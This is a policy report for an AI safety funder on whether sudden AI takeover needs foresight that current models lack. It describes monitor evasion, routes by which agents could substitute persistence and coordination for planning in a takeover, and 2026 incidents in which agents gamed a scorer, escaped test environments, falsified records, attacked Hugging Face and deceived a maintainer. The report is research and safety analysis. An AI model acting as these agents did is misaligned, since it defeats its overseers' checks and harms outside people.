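# Reallocating AI safety effort if sudden takeover needs capabilities current models lack

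## The decision and the risks it weighs

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. One such harm is takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over the institutions that people now run. Some people in the field argue that a sudden takeover would require an AI system to carry out a plan that nobody has carried out before, and that current models cannot work out such a plan in advance. If they are right, some of the money and staff now committed to preventing sudden takeover might do more good against other dangers.

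Suppose a funder spends most of its 100 million dollars a year on preventing AI takeover, and an adviser says that current models cannot plan one. That claim doesn't settle whether the funder should move the money. It is about present models, but the grants pay for results that will arrive in two to six years. It also covers only planned takeover, which is one of several ways AI could do catastrophic harm. And some of the grants may be worth making even if the adviser is right, because a tool that catches an AI agent stealing passwords works just as well when a human told the agent to steal them.

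### The risks

The funder needs names for the risks it could spend money to reduce. Writers on the subject use several of these terms loosely, so the table gives each term one meaning. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | AI systems seize decisive control over human institutions within days to months, by a plan that has no precedent | Within three weeks, AI systems that run data centres lock out their operators and cut a government off from its own army |
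| Gradual takeover | AI systems come to hold decisive control through many ordinary steps, with no single decisive plan | Over twenty years, banks, ministries and courts hand over one decision after another, until no human body could take them back |
| Active loss of control | AI systems undermine human control, and people have no clear way to regain it | An agent switches off its monitor and copies itself to servers its developer cannot reach |
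| Passive loss of control | People delegate important decisions and stop overseeing them, and have no clear way to regain control | A power grid comes to depend on AI dispatch that no engineer can follow or replace |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause harm | A gang uses a model to break into a hospital's network and demands a ransom |
| Structural risk | Harm arises from competition, delegation or the interaction of many actors, with no single one at fault | Rival developers each shorten their safety tests because the others have |
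| Resource accumulation | AI systems gain money, computing power, access or influence by familiar methods | An agent sells translations online and rents more servers with the proceeds |

Loss of control is the broadest of these terms and the easiest to confuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, reserves it for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes the passive form as delegation to systems whose decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, and notes that researchers have focused mostly on active, unintended cases. A budget that follows the field's attention will therefore favour those cases, which the adviser's claim affects most.

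Other definitions set the bar lower. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which humans lose control when they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that people can lose it through AI far below superintelligence, without any AI system gaining control of anything. The definition matters to a funder because it could determine whether the adviser's claim applies to almost all of a grant "against loss of control" or almost none of it. The table uses the narrower meaning.

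Barrett and colleagues list the speed of a takeover separately from whether the AI system works against its overseers. Sudden takeover is always active, while gradual takeover can be active, passive or a mix of both. The contrast between fast and slow owes much to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which distinguishes a "decisive" hypothesis (an abrupt, large-scale event) from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger makes it collapse. The accumulative hypothesis fits the table imperfectly because it ends in collapse and need not leave AI systems in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence that is closer to gradual takeover.

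The classes also overlap. A person who orders an AI system to escape its controls commits misuse and brings about active loss of control in the same act. Resource accumulation can be a harm itself or the first stage of something worse. Kasirzadeh restates the familiar argument that resources help with almost any final goal, so very different systems might all seek them. Modest cases already exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, points to agents that earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running, which takes no unprecedented plan.

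### Habit and simulation

The adviser's claim rests on an old distinction in psychology between acting from habit, which past reward has shaped, and acting by working out where an action would lead. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews the experiments that separate the two. In a typical one, the experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food and then makes the food unpalatable. A rat that was pressing to get the food now presses less, while a rat pressing from habit carries on, because the habit does not depend on what the food is now worth. Habit is quick and takes little computation. Working out consequences takes more, since it means searching through possible future states using an internal model, but it adapts when circumstances change. Dolan and Dayan think the two are probably ends of a spectrum, which is a reason to be cautious about any claim that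 a system simply has one and lacks the other.

Driving involves both planning and habit. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) describes how a learner plans each manoeuvre, while a practised driver changes gear automatically. If a bridge on the practised driver's way to work is closed, the habit of turning left at the church doesn't help. The driver has to imagine routes they have never driven, compare them and pick one. This is counterfactual simulation, which means using an internal model of the world to work out what would follow from untried actions. If the driver gets the route wrong, they turn round and lose ten minutes.

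*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) draws a similar distinction in machine learning, between a policy and a predictive model. A policy gives the probability of each possible action, given the task and the history so far. A predictive model gives the probability of each possible next observation, given that history and a candidate action. A system with only a policy can do well in situations close to those it trained on. Adding a predictive model lets it also simulate sequences of untried actions, score where each one ends and choose the best. The system usually carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence, then observes the result and plans again, so that feedback corrects the model's errors before they accumulate.

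A takeover would lack most of these advantages. An AI system attempting one might have to lock the operators of several power companies out of their control rooms, stop the government from switching off the data centres it runs on, and still have working hardware a month later. Training never rewarded it for doing this, so it has no habits to rely on. It cannot rehearse the whole plan on a real country, and Zhu notes that accurate simulators are hard to build even for physical settings that involve human interaction. It also cannot learn from failure, because a failed first attempt would warn its targets, who would then shut it down and look for copies. Planning again after each step helps less than it does on the road, since the first hostile step is irreversible and the system would discover a mistake about how the army will respond only when the army responds. The plan therefore has to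 be mostly right before it begins. This is why those who accept the adviser's claim think sudden takeover needs counterfactual simulation good enough for a one-shot plan in the real world, a capability they believe current models lack.

### The three parts of the premise

The funder has to judge three claims: that sudden takeover needs the missing capability, that current systems lack it, and that it will stay absent while the funded work takes effect. Each claim can be false while the other two are true, and the case for moving money fails if any one is false. If the claims were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true would be about 51 percent.

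**The capability is needed.** Suppose current AI systems lack the foresight to plan against opponents who fight back, and will go on lacking it for a decade. Sudden takeover might still be possible if the plan breaks up into pieces that an AI system can practise. An agent can rehearse breaking into networks in a test environment, and it can try out persuasion on one person after another. It would then have practised each piece, though not the combination. Alternatively, many copies of an agent might try many approaches that take little effort, most of which fail unnoticed, and build on whichever one works. Whether the capability is needed depends on whether practised pieces and luck can substitute for foresight, which is an open question.

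*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it comes within a fixed margin of the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. The proof assumes that the agent observes its environment fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops that assumption, allows for chance, and shows that less general agents contain such a model too. Flexible success at goals with many steps therefore seems to require more than habit, which supports the first part of the premise. But the second part is harder to defend the more generally competent current agents are, because such competence suggests that they do have a model of the world. A defender of the premise can reply that the theorem covers only the environment in which the agent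 performs well, and that an accurate model of software or office work may be of little use for predicting what a military general staff will do.

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that large language models extract correlations between bits of language and have no world models. An experiment by Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, seemed to show this on a small scale. They trained small networks, similar to language models, on turn-by-turn records of taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks found good routes, but the street map implied by those routes contained streets that could not exist, and the networks performed worse when forced to take detours.

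Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the internal workings of one of these networks, the one trained on random walks through Manhattan, and found a highly faithful map of the intersections and the streets between them. A separate mechanism, a kind of compass, handled steering. With the compass disabled, the network still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. The bad routes that had been taken as proof of a bad map could equally have come from poor use of a good one. Navigating Manhattan is a toy problem, and we can't infer from it whether the strongest current models could foresee the course of a coup. But it does show that even a striking run of failures is weak evidence that the underlying capability is absent. A system that has the capability but uses it badly may also need only a modest repair.

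Reallocating effort assumes that the missing capability will stay absent long enough, but changes in training may improve it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the same Manhattan taxi rides with a different training objective, and the reconstructed map was visibly closer to the real one. Developers are also working on the capability directly. In a survey, Zhu describes several projects that train language models to predict the consequences of actions, but cautions that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons.

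How long the premise must hold depends on the grant. It must hold from the time the work is funded until the results can be used, and then for as long as people would rely on them. If the capability arrives in year three of a four-year programme, the premise becomes false, even though the adviser was right when the funder asked. Related abilities have improved quickly over periods of that length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the doubling time for the length of task that agents can complete on their own at about seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length would grow roughly elevenfold in two years and more than a hundredfold in four. Counterfactual simulation need not improve in step with task length, but a funder who expects it to stand still during such growth ought to have a reason.

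### Likelihood and importance

A funder who accepts all three parts can conclude only that sudden takeover is less likely for now. The total risk over the longer term depends on what people do with the delay. Building better oversight would reduce it, but connecting AI systems to more power stations and armies could leave the danger larger than it would have been without the delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated in February that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, but that decisions made today would shape whether future systems do.

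A less likely risk can still be the more important one to work on. Suppose the premise lowers the chance of sudden takeover over some period from 4 percent to 1 percent, and a grant would remove a tenth of the remaining risk, or 0.1 percentage points. If the same money would remove only a hundredth of a 5 percent misuse risk of equal severity, or 0.05 percentage points, the grant against takeover does twice as much good. These numbers are made up, and others would reverse the answer. The premise lowers the takeover risk but leaves misuse, structural risk and resource accumulation as large as they were, so the case for moving money has to rest on what the money can achieve against each risk.

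*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes what policymakers call the evidence dilemma: early measures against an emerging risk can turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence can mean that nobody prepares for it. If sudden takeover needs capabilities current models lack, early work on it is more likely to be unnecessary or ineffective. But that does little to reduce the harm of being unprepared, especially where the research takes years to mature and cannot be hurried once the evidence is in.

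The funder therefore decides in a fixed order. It first tests the three parts and puts a probability on the premise, then sorts the risks by how far each one depends on the missing capability. Next, it grades every agenda, meaning each line of research or governance work, by how much of its value would remain if the premise were true. The funder can use those grades to work out how confident it must be before the next million dollars does more good elsewhere, and then decide how much to move and how fast. Before moving any money, it writes down which observations would lead it to move the money back.

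## Do current models lack what a sudden takeover needs?

Researchers can't responsibly let an AI system attempt a takeover to see whether it could, so the evidence about the missing capability is indirect. They test separate skills in artificial settings, measure the length of tasks AI agents can finish, and study what agents do when safeguards fail. Until mid-2026, the funder would have had to rely mostly on tests. Then several organisations disclosed that agents had broken into real computer systems, and their investigations showed how agents behave over hours and days when nobody is directing them.

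### What agents could do in early 2026

In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems could not yet work on their own for long. Agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer tasks, which would be a serious handicap in a takeover lasting weeks.

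METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, whether the AI agents of February and March could run a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that operate without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

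METR found that agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting a program or finding a security flaw. They did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or a model of what an adversary would do. A takeover plan depends on all three, so these findings, which informed METR's verdict, are more relevant to the premise than the verdict itself. They are the closest thing to direct support for the claim that current systems lack a capability that sudden takeover needs. But agents that do much worse on such challenges may still be able to complete some of them, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

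Monitoring was also part of what held the agents back. The most capable models could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down, so a monitor could read a plan while the agent was still forming it. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. A design change that let models reason at length without writing could therefore make agents harder to stop, even if their foresight stayed the same.

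The Frontier Risk Report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to cover tracks among them. The agents generally did this to finish a hard task, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power.

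### How long a task agents can finish

METR also tracks progress with the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is a measure of difficulty and doesn't directly show how long an agent can run unattended. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

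METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with seven months for the whole period since 2019. At the faster rate, the time horizon grows about sevenfold in a year.

The figures for the newest models are the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. It treats any value above 16 hours as unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a result of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The top of the confidence interval is more than six times the bottom, a difference equivalent to nearly a year of progress at the recent rate. Choices in the analysis add further error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes one correction that lowered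 recent models' results by up to 20 percent.

Even exact time-horizon figures would not settle whether current models lack what a sudden takeover needs, because the tasks behind them are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. A takeover would be extremely messy, and a model could double its time horizon several times while remaining poor at predicting how a defence ministry would respond to an attack. The trend does, however, undermine any confidence that February's limits on autonomous work would last until a grant produced results.

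### Why weak evidence is not evidence of absence

Foresight is only one of the things an AI system might need. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists eight properties drawn from threat models (accounts of how a harm could come about) and reviews 19 studies that tested for them. Three authors independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to, covered all of that property, and produced findings that would carry over to the real world. They settled disagreements by majority vote and combined the scores into a rating for each property.

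| Property | Meaning | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals independently across many kinds of task | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself and keeping the copies running without help | Speculative: two studies point in opposite directions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal when circumstances change | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do | Weakly plausible |
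| Reward hacking | Earning a high score by means the developer did not intend | Weakly plausible: two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid shutdown or modification | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible: the best study found evidence against it |
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in order to reach a goal | Weakly plausible: the property with the broadest evidence |

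Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". Their ratings describe how good the evidence is and which way it points, not how likely the outcome is. The overall rating is low mainly because the studies used artificial settings and none had high real-world validity. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it predates the incidents of 2026.

How much a failed search for a capability should reassure the funder depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let *p* be the probability, before a test, that a model has some dangerous ability. Let *d* be the chance that the test finds the ability if it is there, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if it isn't. After a test that finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability is

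*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose *p* is 30 percent and *f* is 5 percent. If a test finds nothing, the probability falls to about 4 percent when *d* is 90 percent, but only to about 27 percent when *d* is 20 percent, so the funder learns almost nothing from the weaker test. Tests for the most dangerous properties may have to stay weak because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, making them realistic could be irresponsible.

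Weak evidence should not alarm the funder much either. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones, so their sample probably favours positive findings. The review's eight properties also don't include counterfactual simulation. Agency comes closest, but a system could pursue complicated goals very independently and still misjudge how its opponents would react. Citing the review for or against the premise therefore requires a further argument about how the eight properties relate to foresight.

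### The incidents of summer 2026

The largest incident happened at OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces it to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant to keep many of these agents offline and separate. By late May an agent had reached the internet, and by late June agents had administrator access to an internal software store. On 4 July their activity took the store down. Engineers closed some of the openings and rebuilt the store, which unintentionally wiped the agents' messages, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

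OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Staff discovered the activity after a security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first note.

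The agents did all this to cheat on a test. OpenAI had given them 898 cybersecurity problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved and some that were impossible. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers, but they expected an automated scorer to check their method, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the shortcut would have worked anyway and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

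Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the agents they examined had falsified parts of their records on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents always gave their aim as tricking the scorer, not hiding from people, though the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler tampering. Some agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. The investigation did not cover how much further the others might have gone, and this remains unknown. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the Hugging Face attack.

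The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a smaller incident in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access deliberately open and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious sequence, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no resulting harm. No agent tried to break out of the test environment.

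After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). It later found a fourth. In all four, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. One model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Another broke into a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic (2026) counted seven runs across the four incidents, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Every model worked alone on its assigned task, and none tried to conceal what it had done.

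### Foresight or persistence

The incidents make February's judgement about autonomous operation look out of date. Agents worked for many hours without direction and recovered from setbacks. At OpenAI, some projects continued after the agents that began them had stopped. At least on computer networks, current systems no longer seem to lack persistence.

Foresight is harder to find in the record. Claude Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its malicious software. To open the account it needed an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money. It tried several ways of getting the money, failed, then went back a step and found an email provider it could use. This was resourceful, but the agent reacted to obstacles as it met them rather than anticipating them. Each mistake had minor consequences and was immediately apparent to the agent. Much of what the agents did at OpenAI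 followed the same pattern of probing, reading the response and sharing the result.

The mistake about the scorer is more revealing. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, so they seem to have misjudged the people who built the test. In fairness, they had read the published description of the test, which included the check, and a human expert might have made the same error. But a takeover plan would contain many such assumptions about institutions that publish much less about themselves, and one error on that scale could ruin it.

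Anthropic's incidents raise a similar doubt about whether the models could tell what was real. In July the company wrote that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, but by September the company had changed its mind. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. A system that deceives itself about whether its actions are real would be badly suited to a plan it could try only once. But the model was capable of recognising a real system, and better training might fix such a fault fairly quickly.

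The theorem that general agents must contain world models is consistent with this record, because it covers only the environment in which an agent performs well. The agents of summer 2026 performed well in software, finding and combining new flaws, so they very probably had a usable model of it. They did worse with people. The AISI agent's invented identities did not persuade the maintainer, and another target, a member of the public, suspected the agent's code and opened it in an isolated environment. These examples do not show that models cannot predict people, because there are few of them and AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

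### What mathematical proofs add

AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures in 2026. Such a proof has no precedent to copy, and finding it can require a long chain of steps whose value becomes clear only at the end. Anyone who argues that current models lack foresight because they can only recombine what they have practised has to explain these results.

The better argument for the premise is that a system can solve a mathematics problem even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose it finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand, and a computer can recognise a correct proof. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of having found at least one is more than 99 percent. A system that drew up takeover plans with the same success rate would have no such checker, so it would have to choose one plan and carry it out, with a 0.1 percent chance of success.

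Mathematics also has fixed rules that are fully available to the system, whereas generals and bank regulators change their behaviour in response to what others are trying to do. METR makes a similar distinction between tasks where progress is easy to verify and tasks that involve adversaries. The proofs are therefore good evidence that models can search deeply in a world they can simulate exactly, but only weak evidence that they can simulate a country. They would be stronger evidence if developers built simulations of institutions accurate enough to serve the same role as the proof checker.

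### Substitutes for foresight

Sudden takeover might not need foresight if AI systems could work around their lack of it. The most obvious way would be to make failures recoverable, because a system that can fail without consequences needs much less foresight. If a plan has 50 steps, each with a 95 percent chance of working, and any failure ends the plan, it succeeds about 8 percent of the time. If the system can quietly retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the plan succeeds about 88 percent of the time.

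The previous section gave a reason to think that a takeover allows no such retries, because a failed attempt would warn its targets. The OpenAI incident weakens that reason, since a warning helps only if someone recognises it and acts. A team there saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance. After the repairs, OpenAI restarted its tests and the agents found new ways in. The same sequence of quiet failures would now be harder to repeat there, because OpenAI has since required monitoring of the models' written reasoning in such tests. It found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

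The agents also benefited from working as a group. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the test, so that others could learn from the results. A single agent could not have run some of these experiments because it would not have survived them. The researchers think the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. The group also had some central direction, with one coordinating agent sending out roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

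The group was also wasteful. Agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. They spent most of their effort looking for a general method of fooling the scorer and never found one, at least during the week the investigators studied. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. More agents also mean more copies of the same mistaken assumption, as the episode with the scorer showed.

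Human helpers could supply the judgement that models lack. A retired officer who knows how an army's chain of command works in a crisis might correct a plan that no model could get right. The AISI agent tried to enlist strangers by deception and failed, but paid or willing helpers would be easier to recruit. Such help makes people partly responsible, and a plan a human designs for AI systems to carry out is closer to misuse than to the takeover the adviser has in mind.

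These substitutes seem to work best early in a takeover, when agents are gaining access to computers and can try again after a failure. They seem weakest once the agents attack openly. Rehearsing an attack on one power company would alert the others, and a thousand agents cannot each try a different way of disarming the same army. A sudden takeover might therefore still need some foresight, but much less than the premise assumes.

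### How experts read the same evidence

Anthropic had earlier rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for previous models. In August it raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A risk rating can rise because models have become more capable, they behave worse or safeguards look weaker, so the change does not show that Anthropic's models gained foresight. Anthropic also thought the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating.

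Others went much further. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the OpenAI incident, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is a high risk of AI takeover within three years (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If a takeover within three years were sudden, the third part of the premise would fail before many of the funder's grants produced results. A gradual takeover on the same schedule would leave the premise intact.

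Some of OpenAI's findings make short timelines more plausible. During one training run, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and training rewarded this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during training. OpenAI did not intend to teach either behaviour. If ordinary training can produce coordinated attacks as a by-product, the funder cannot assume that models will get better at planning against opponents only when a developer decides to build that ability.

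Gary Marcus and the technology writer Ramez Naam put more weight on the gap between benchmarks and real work. METR's own results partly support them, since agents do worse when tasks are messy or when graders judge the whole result. The summer's incidents are evidence against a strong version of the objection, because the agents were working in real networks, on systems nobody had simplified for them. But these were still technical systems that gave quick, clear feedback.

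Much of the disagreement is about whether unreliability protects against takeover. An agent that fails at four jobs in five would be useless as an accountant but may do very well as an intruder, since it can discard the four failures and keep the success. Marcus and Naam's objection is therefore strongest against a plan that has to work the first time, and much weaker against an attempt made of many small, repeatable steps. Forecasters who expect the decisive stage of a takeover to be repeatable will find the incidents much more frightening than those who don't.

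### Where this leaves the premise

The claim that a sudden takeover needs the capability is more doubtful than it was at the start of 2026. Agents have shown that acting in large numbers and trying repeatedly can replace some foresight, and that people may overlook warnings for weeks. No incident has tested whether the same methods would work against opponents who know they are under attack and can switch off the hardware. A probability of about 60 percent that the capability is needed seems reasonable.

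The best-supported part of the argument is that current systems lack the capability a sudden takeover would need. METR found agents weak at strategy, stealth and modelling adversaries, and in the record from the summer, agents often persisted but rarely predicted people or institutions successfully. But METR studied models from February and March, and in some of the later failures, agents look like they had the ability but used it poorly. If the capability is needed, the chance that current systems lack it might be 80 percent.

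**The capability will stay absent while the work takes effect.** This part of the argument is the weakest, and it gets weaker as the grant gets longer. February's estimate of autonomous operation was out of date by July. The abilities that improved fastest were not the ones current models most lack for a takeover, so foresight won't necessarily arrive on the same schedule. Still, METR expected a closely related ability to change rapidly, and the funder has no positive reason to expect a long delay. If the first two parts are true, the chance that the capability stays absent might be 50 percent over two years and 25 percent over four.

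Multiplying these figures gives the premise a probability of about 24 percent if a grant's results have to hold for two years, and 12 percent if they have to hold for four. The figures are judgements, and another careful reader could double or halve them. The estimate for the third part affects the result most, because it depends on that period as well as on the evidence.

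## Which catastrophic risks remain without the missing capability

The premise lowers a risk only where the catastrophe would require an AI system to have the missing capability. The name of a risk is a poor guide to this, because the same name can cover different series of steps. A criminal can copy last year's cyberattack or attempt a new kind, and either a colonel or an AI system could plan a coup. The funder therefore has to look at the particular steps that lead to the catastrophe.

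### Four questions about a route

Four questions show whether a route needs the missing capability:

1. Who supplies the plan? An AI system needs foresight of its own only if the route requires a plan and no person provides one.
2. Do the steps have precedents? A system can imitate a familiar step without working out its consequences.
3. Does failure allow another try? If it does, persistence can replace foresight.
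4. Does feedback come quickly? A system that sees the result of each step can correct its mistakes before they add up.

A route to catastrophe needs the missing capability only if the AI system must come up with a new plan, can try it only once, and gets no useful feedback until it is too late. A sudden takeover meets all these conditions. Email fraud against a bank's customers doesn't need the capability, because the gang running it decides what to steal, uses tricks that are decades old, sends the message to a million people, and knows by evening which version worked.

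Most routes fall in between, often because one step is much harder than the rest. A plan with thirty familiar steps and one new, irreversible step still needs foresight for that step, unless it can be avoided. The funder should therefore apply the questions to each step and judge the route by its hardest unavoidable step.

It also helps to put a number on the answer. Let *r*₀ be the chance of catastrophe by some route if the premise is false, and *r*₁ the chance if it is true. The route's dependence on the missing capability is then

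1 − *r*₁/*r*₀.

In the earlier example, where the premise cut the chance of sudden takeover from 4 percent to 1 percent, the dependence is 75 percent. This report counts dependence above 60 percent as high and below 20 percent as low, though these cut-offs are arbitrary. A route with low dependence can still be very unlikely. Nobody can measure *r*₀ or *r*₁ directly, but the formula makes clear what the funder is estimating.

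### Misuse

Most of the risk from misuse remains even if AI systems can't foresee how an untried plan will unfold, because people do the planning. The systems contribute knowledge, labour and speed, none of which requires that ability.

A cyberattacker usually loses little from a failed attempt and learns the result within seconds. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI tools in real operations, according to AI companies' own security analyses. Since then, new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent.

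That figure is a count of flaws and doesn't measure damage. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, and defenders can use the same tools to find and repair them. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI to help defenders more in the end. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he argues that cheap programming will remove the trade-off between adding features and fixing bugs, and that a hospital with no security staff could have AI agents install its updates. He also concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner. The harm from cyber misuse will depend on the balance between attack and defence, which has almost nothing to do with whether sudden takeover needs capabilities current models lack.

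Biological misuse is harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. By mid-2026, models had surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical skills relevant to misuse, and users could consistently bypass the safeguards. Models that anyone can download were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a closed model delays access to its abilities by at most a year.

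These figures describe what models could contribute to an attack. Actual attacks are very rare, and Barak notes that attackers also need materials, manufacturing and a means of distribution, and must obtain them without being caught. He thinks information is more likely to be the main obstacle for biological weapons than for any other kind, since many people may be able to get the materials and equipment. An attacker who wants to reproduce something known to be dangerous needs a good tutor, and a model can fill that role without being able to simulate a society.

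The exception is an attack that needs the AI to invent something, such as a pathogen unlike any that exists. The attackers would depend on predictions of how the pathogen would behave in a real population, which they could not check before release. If current models lack counterfactual simulation, they are likely to get such predictions wrong, so this part of the risk shrinks along with the risk of sudden takeover.

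The exception covers only inventions that nobody can test in time, because the others don't require foresight. For example, an attacker can try a new software exploit on a copy of the target within minutes. Human experts could also supply some of the judgement that a model lacks. The premise therefore removes little of the danger from amateurs who follow known methods, and somewhat more of the danger from skilled groups that want to go beyond them.

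### Seizing power with AI's help

A coup, like a sudden takeover, usually allows only one attempt, and feedback comes too late. But a person can plan a coup, as people have for centuries.

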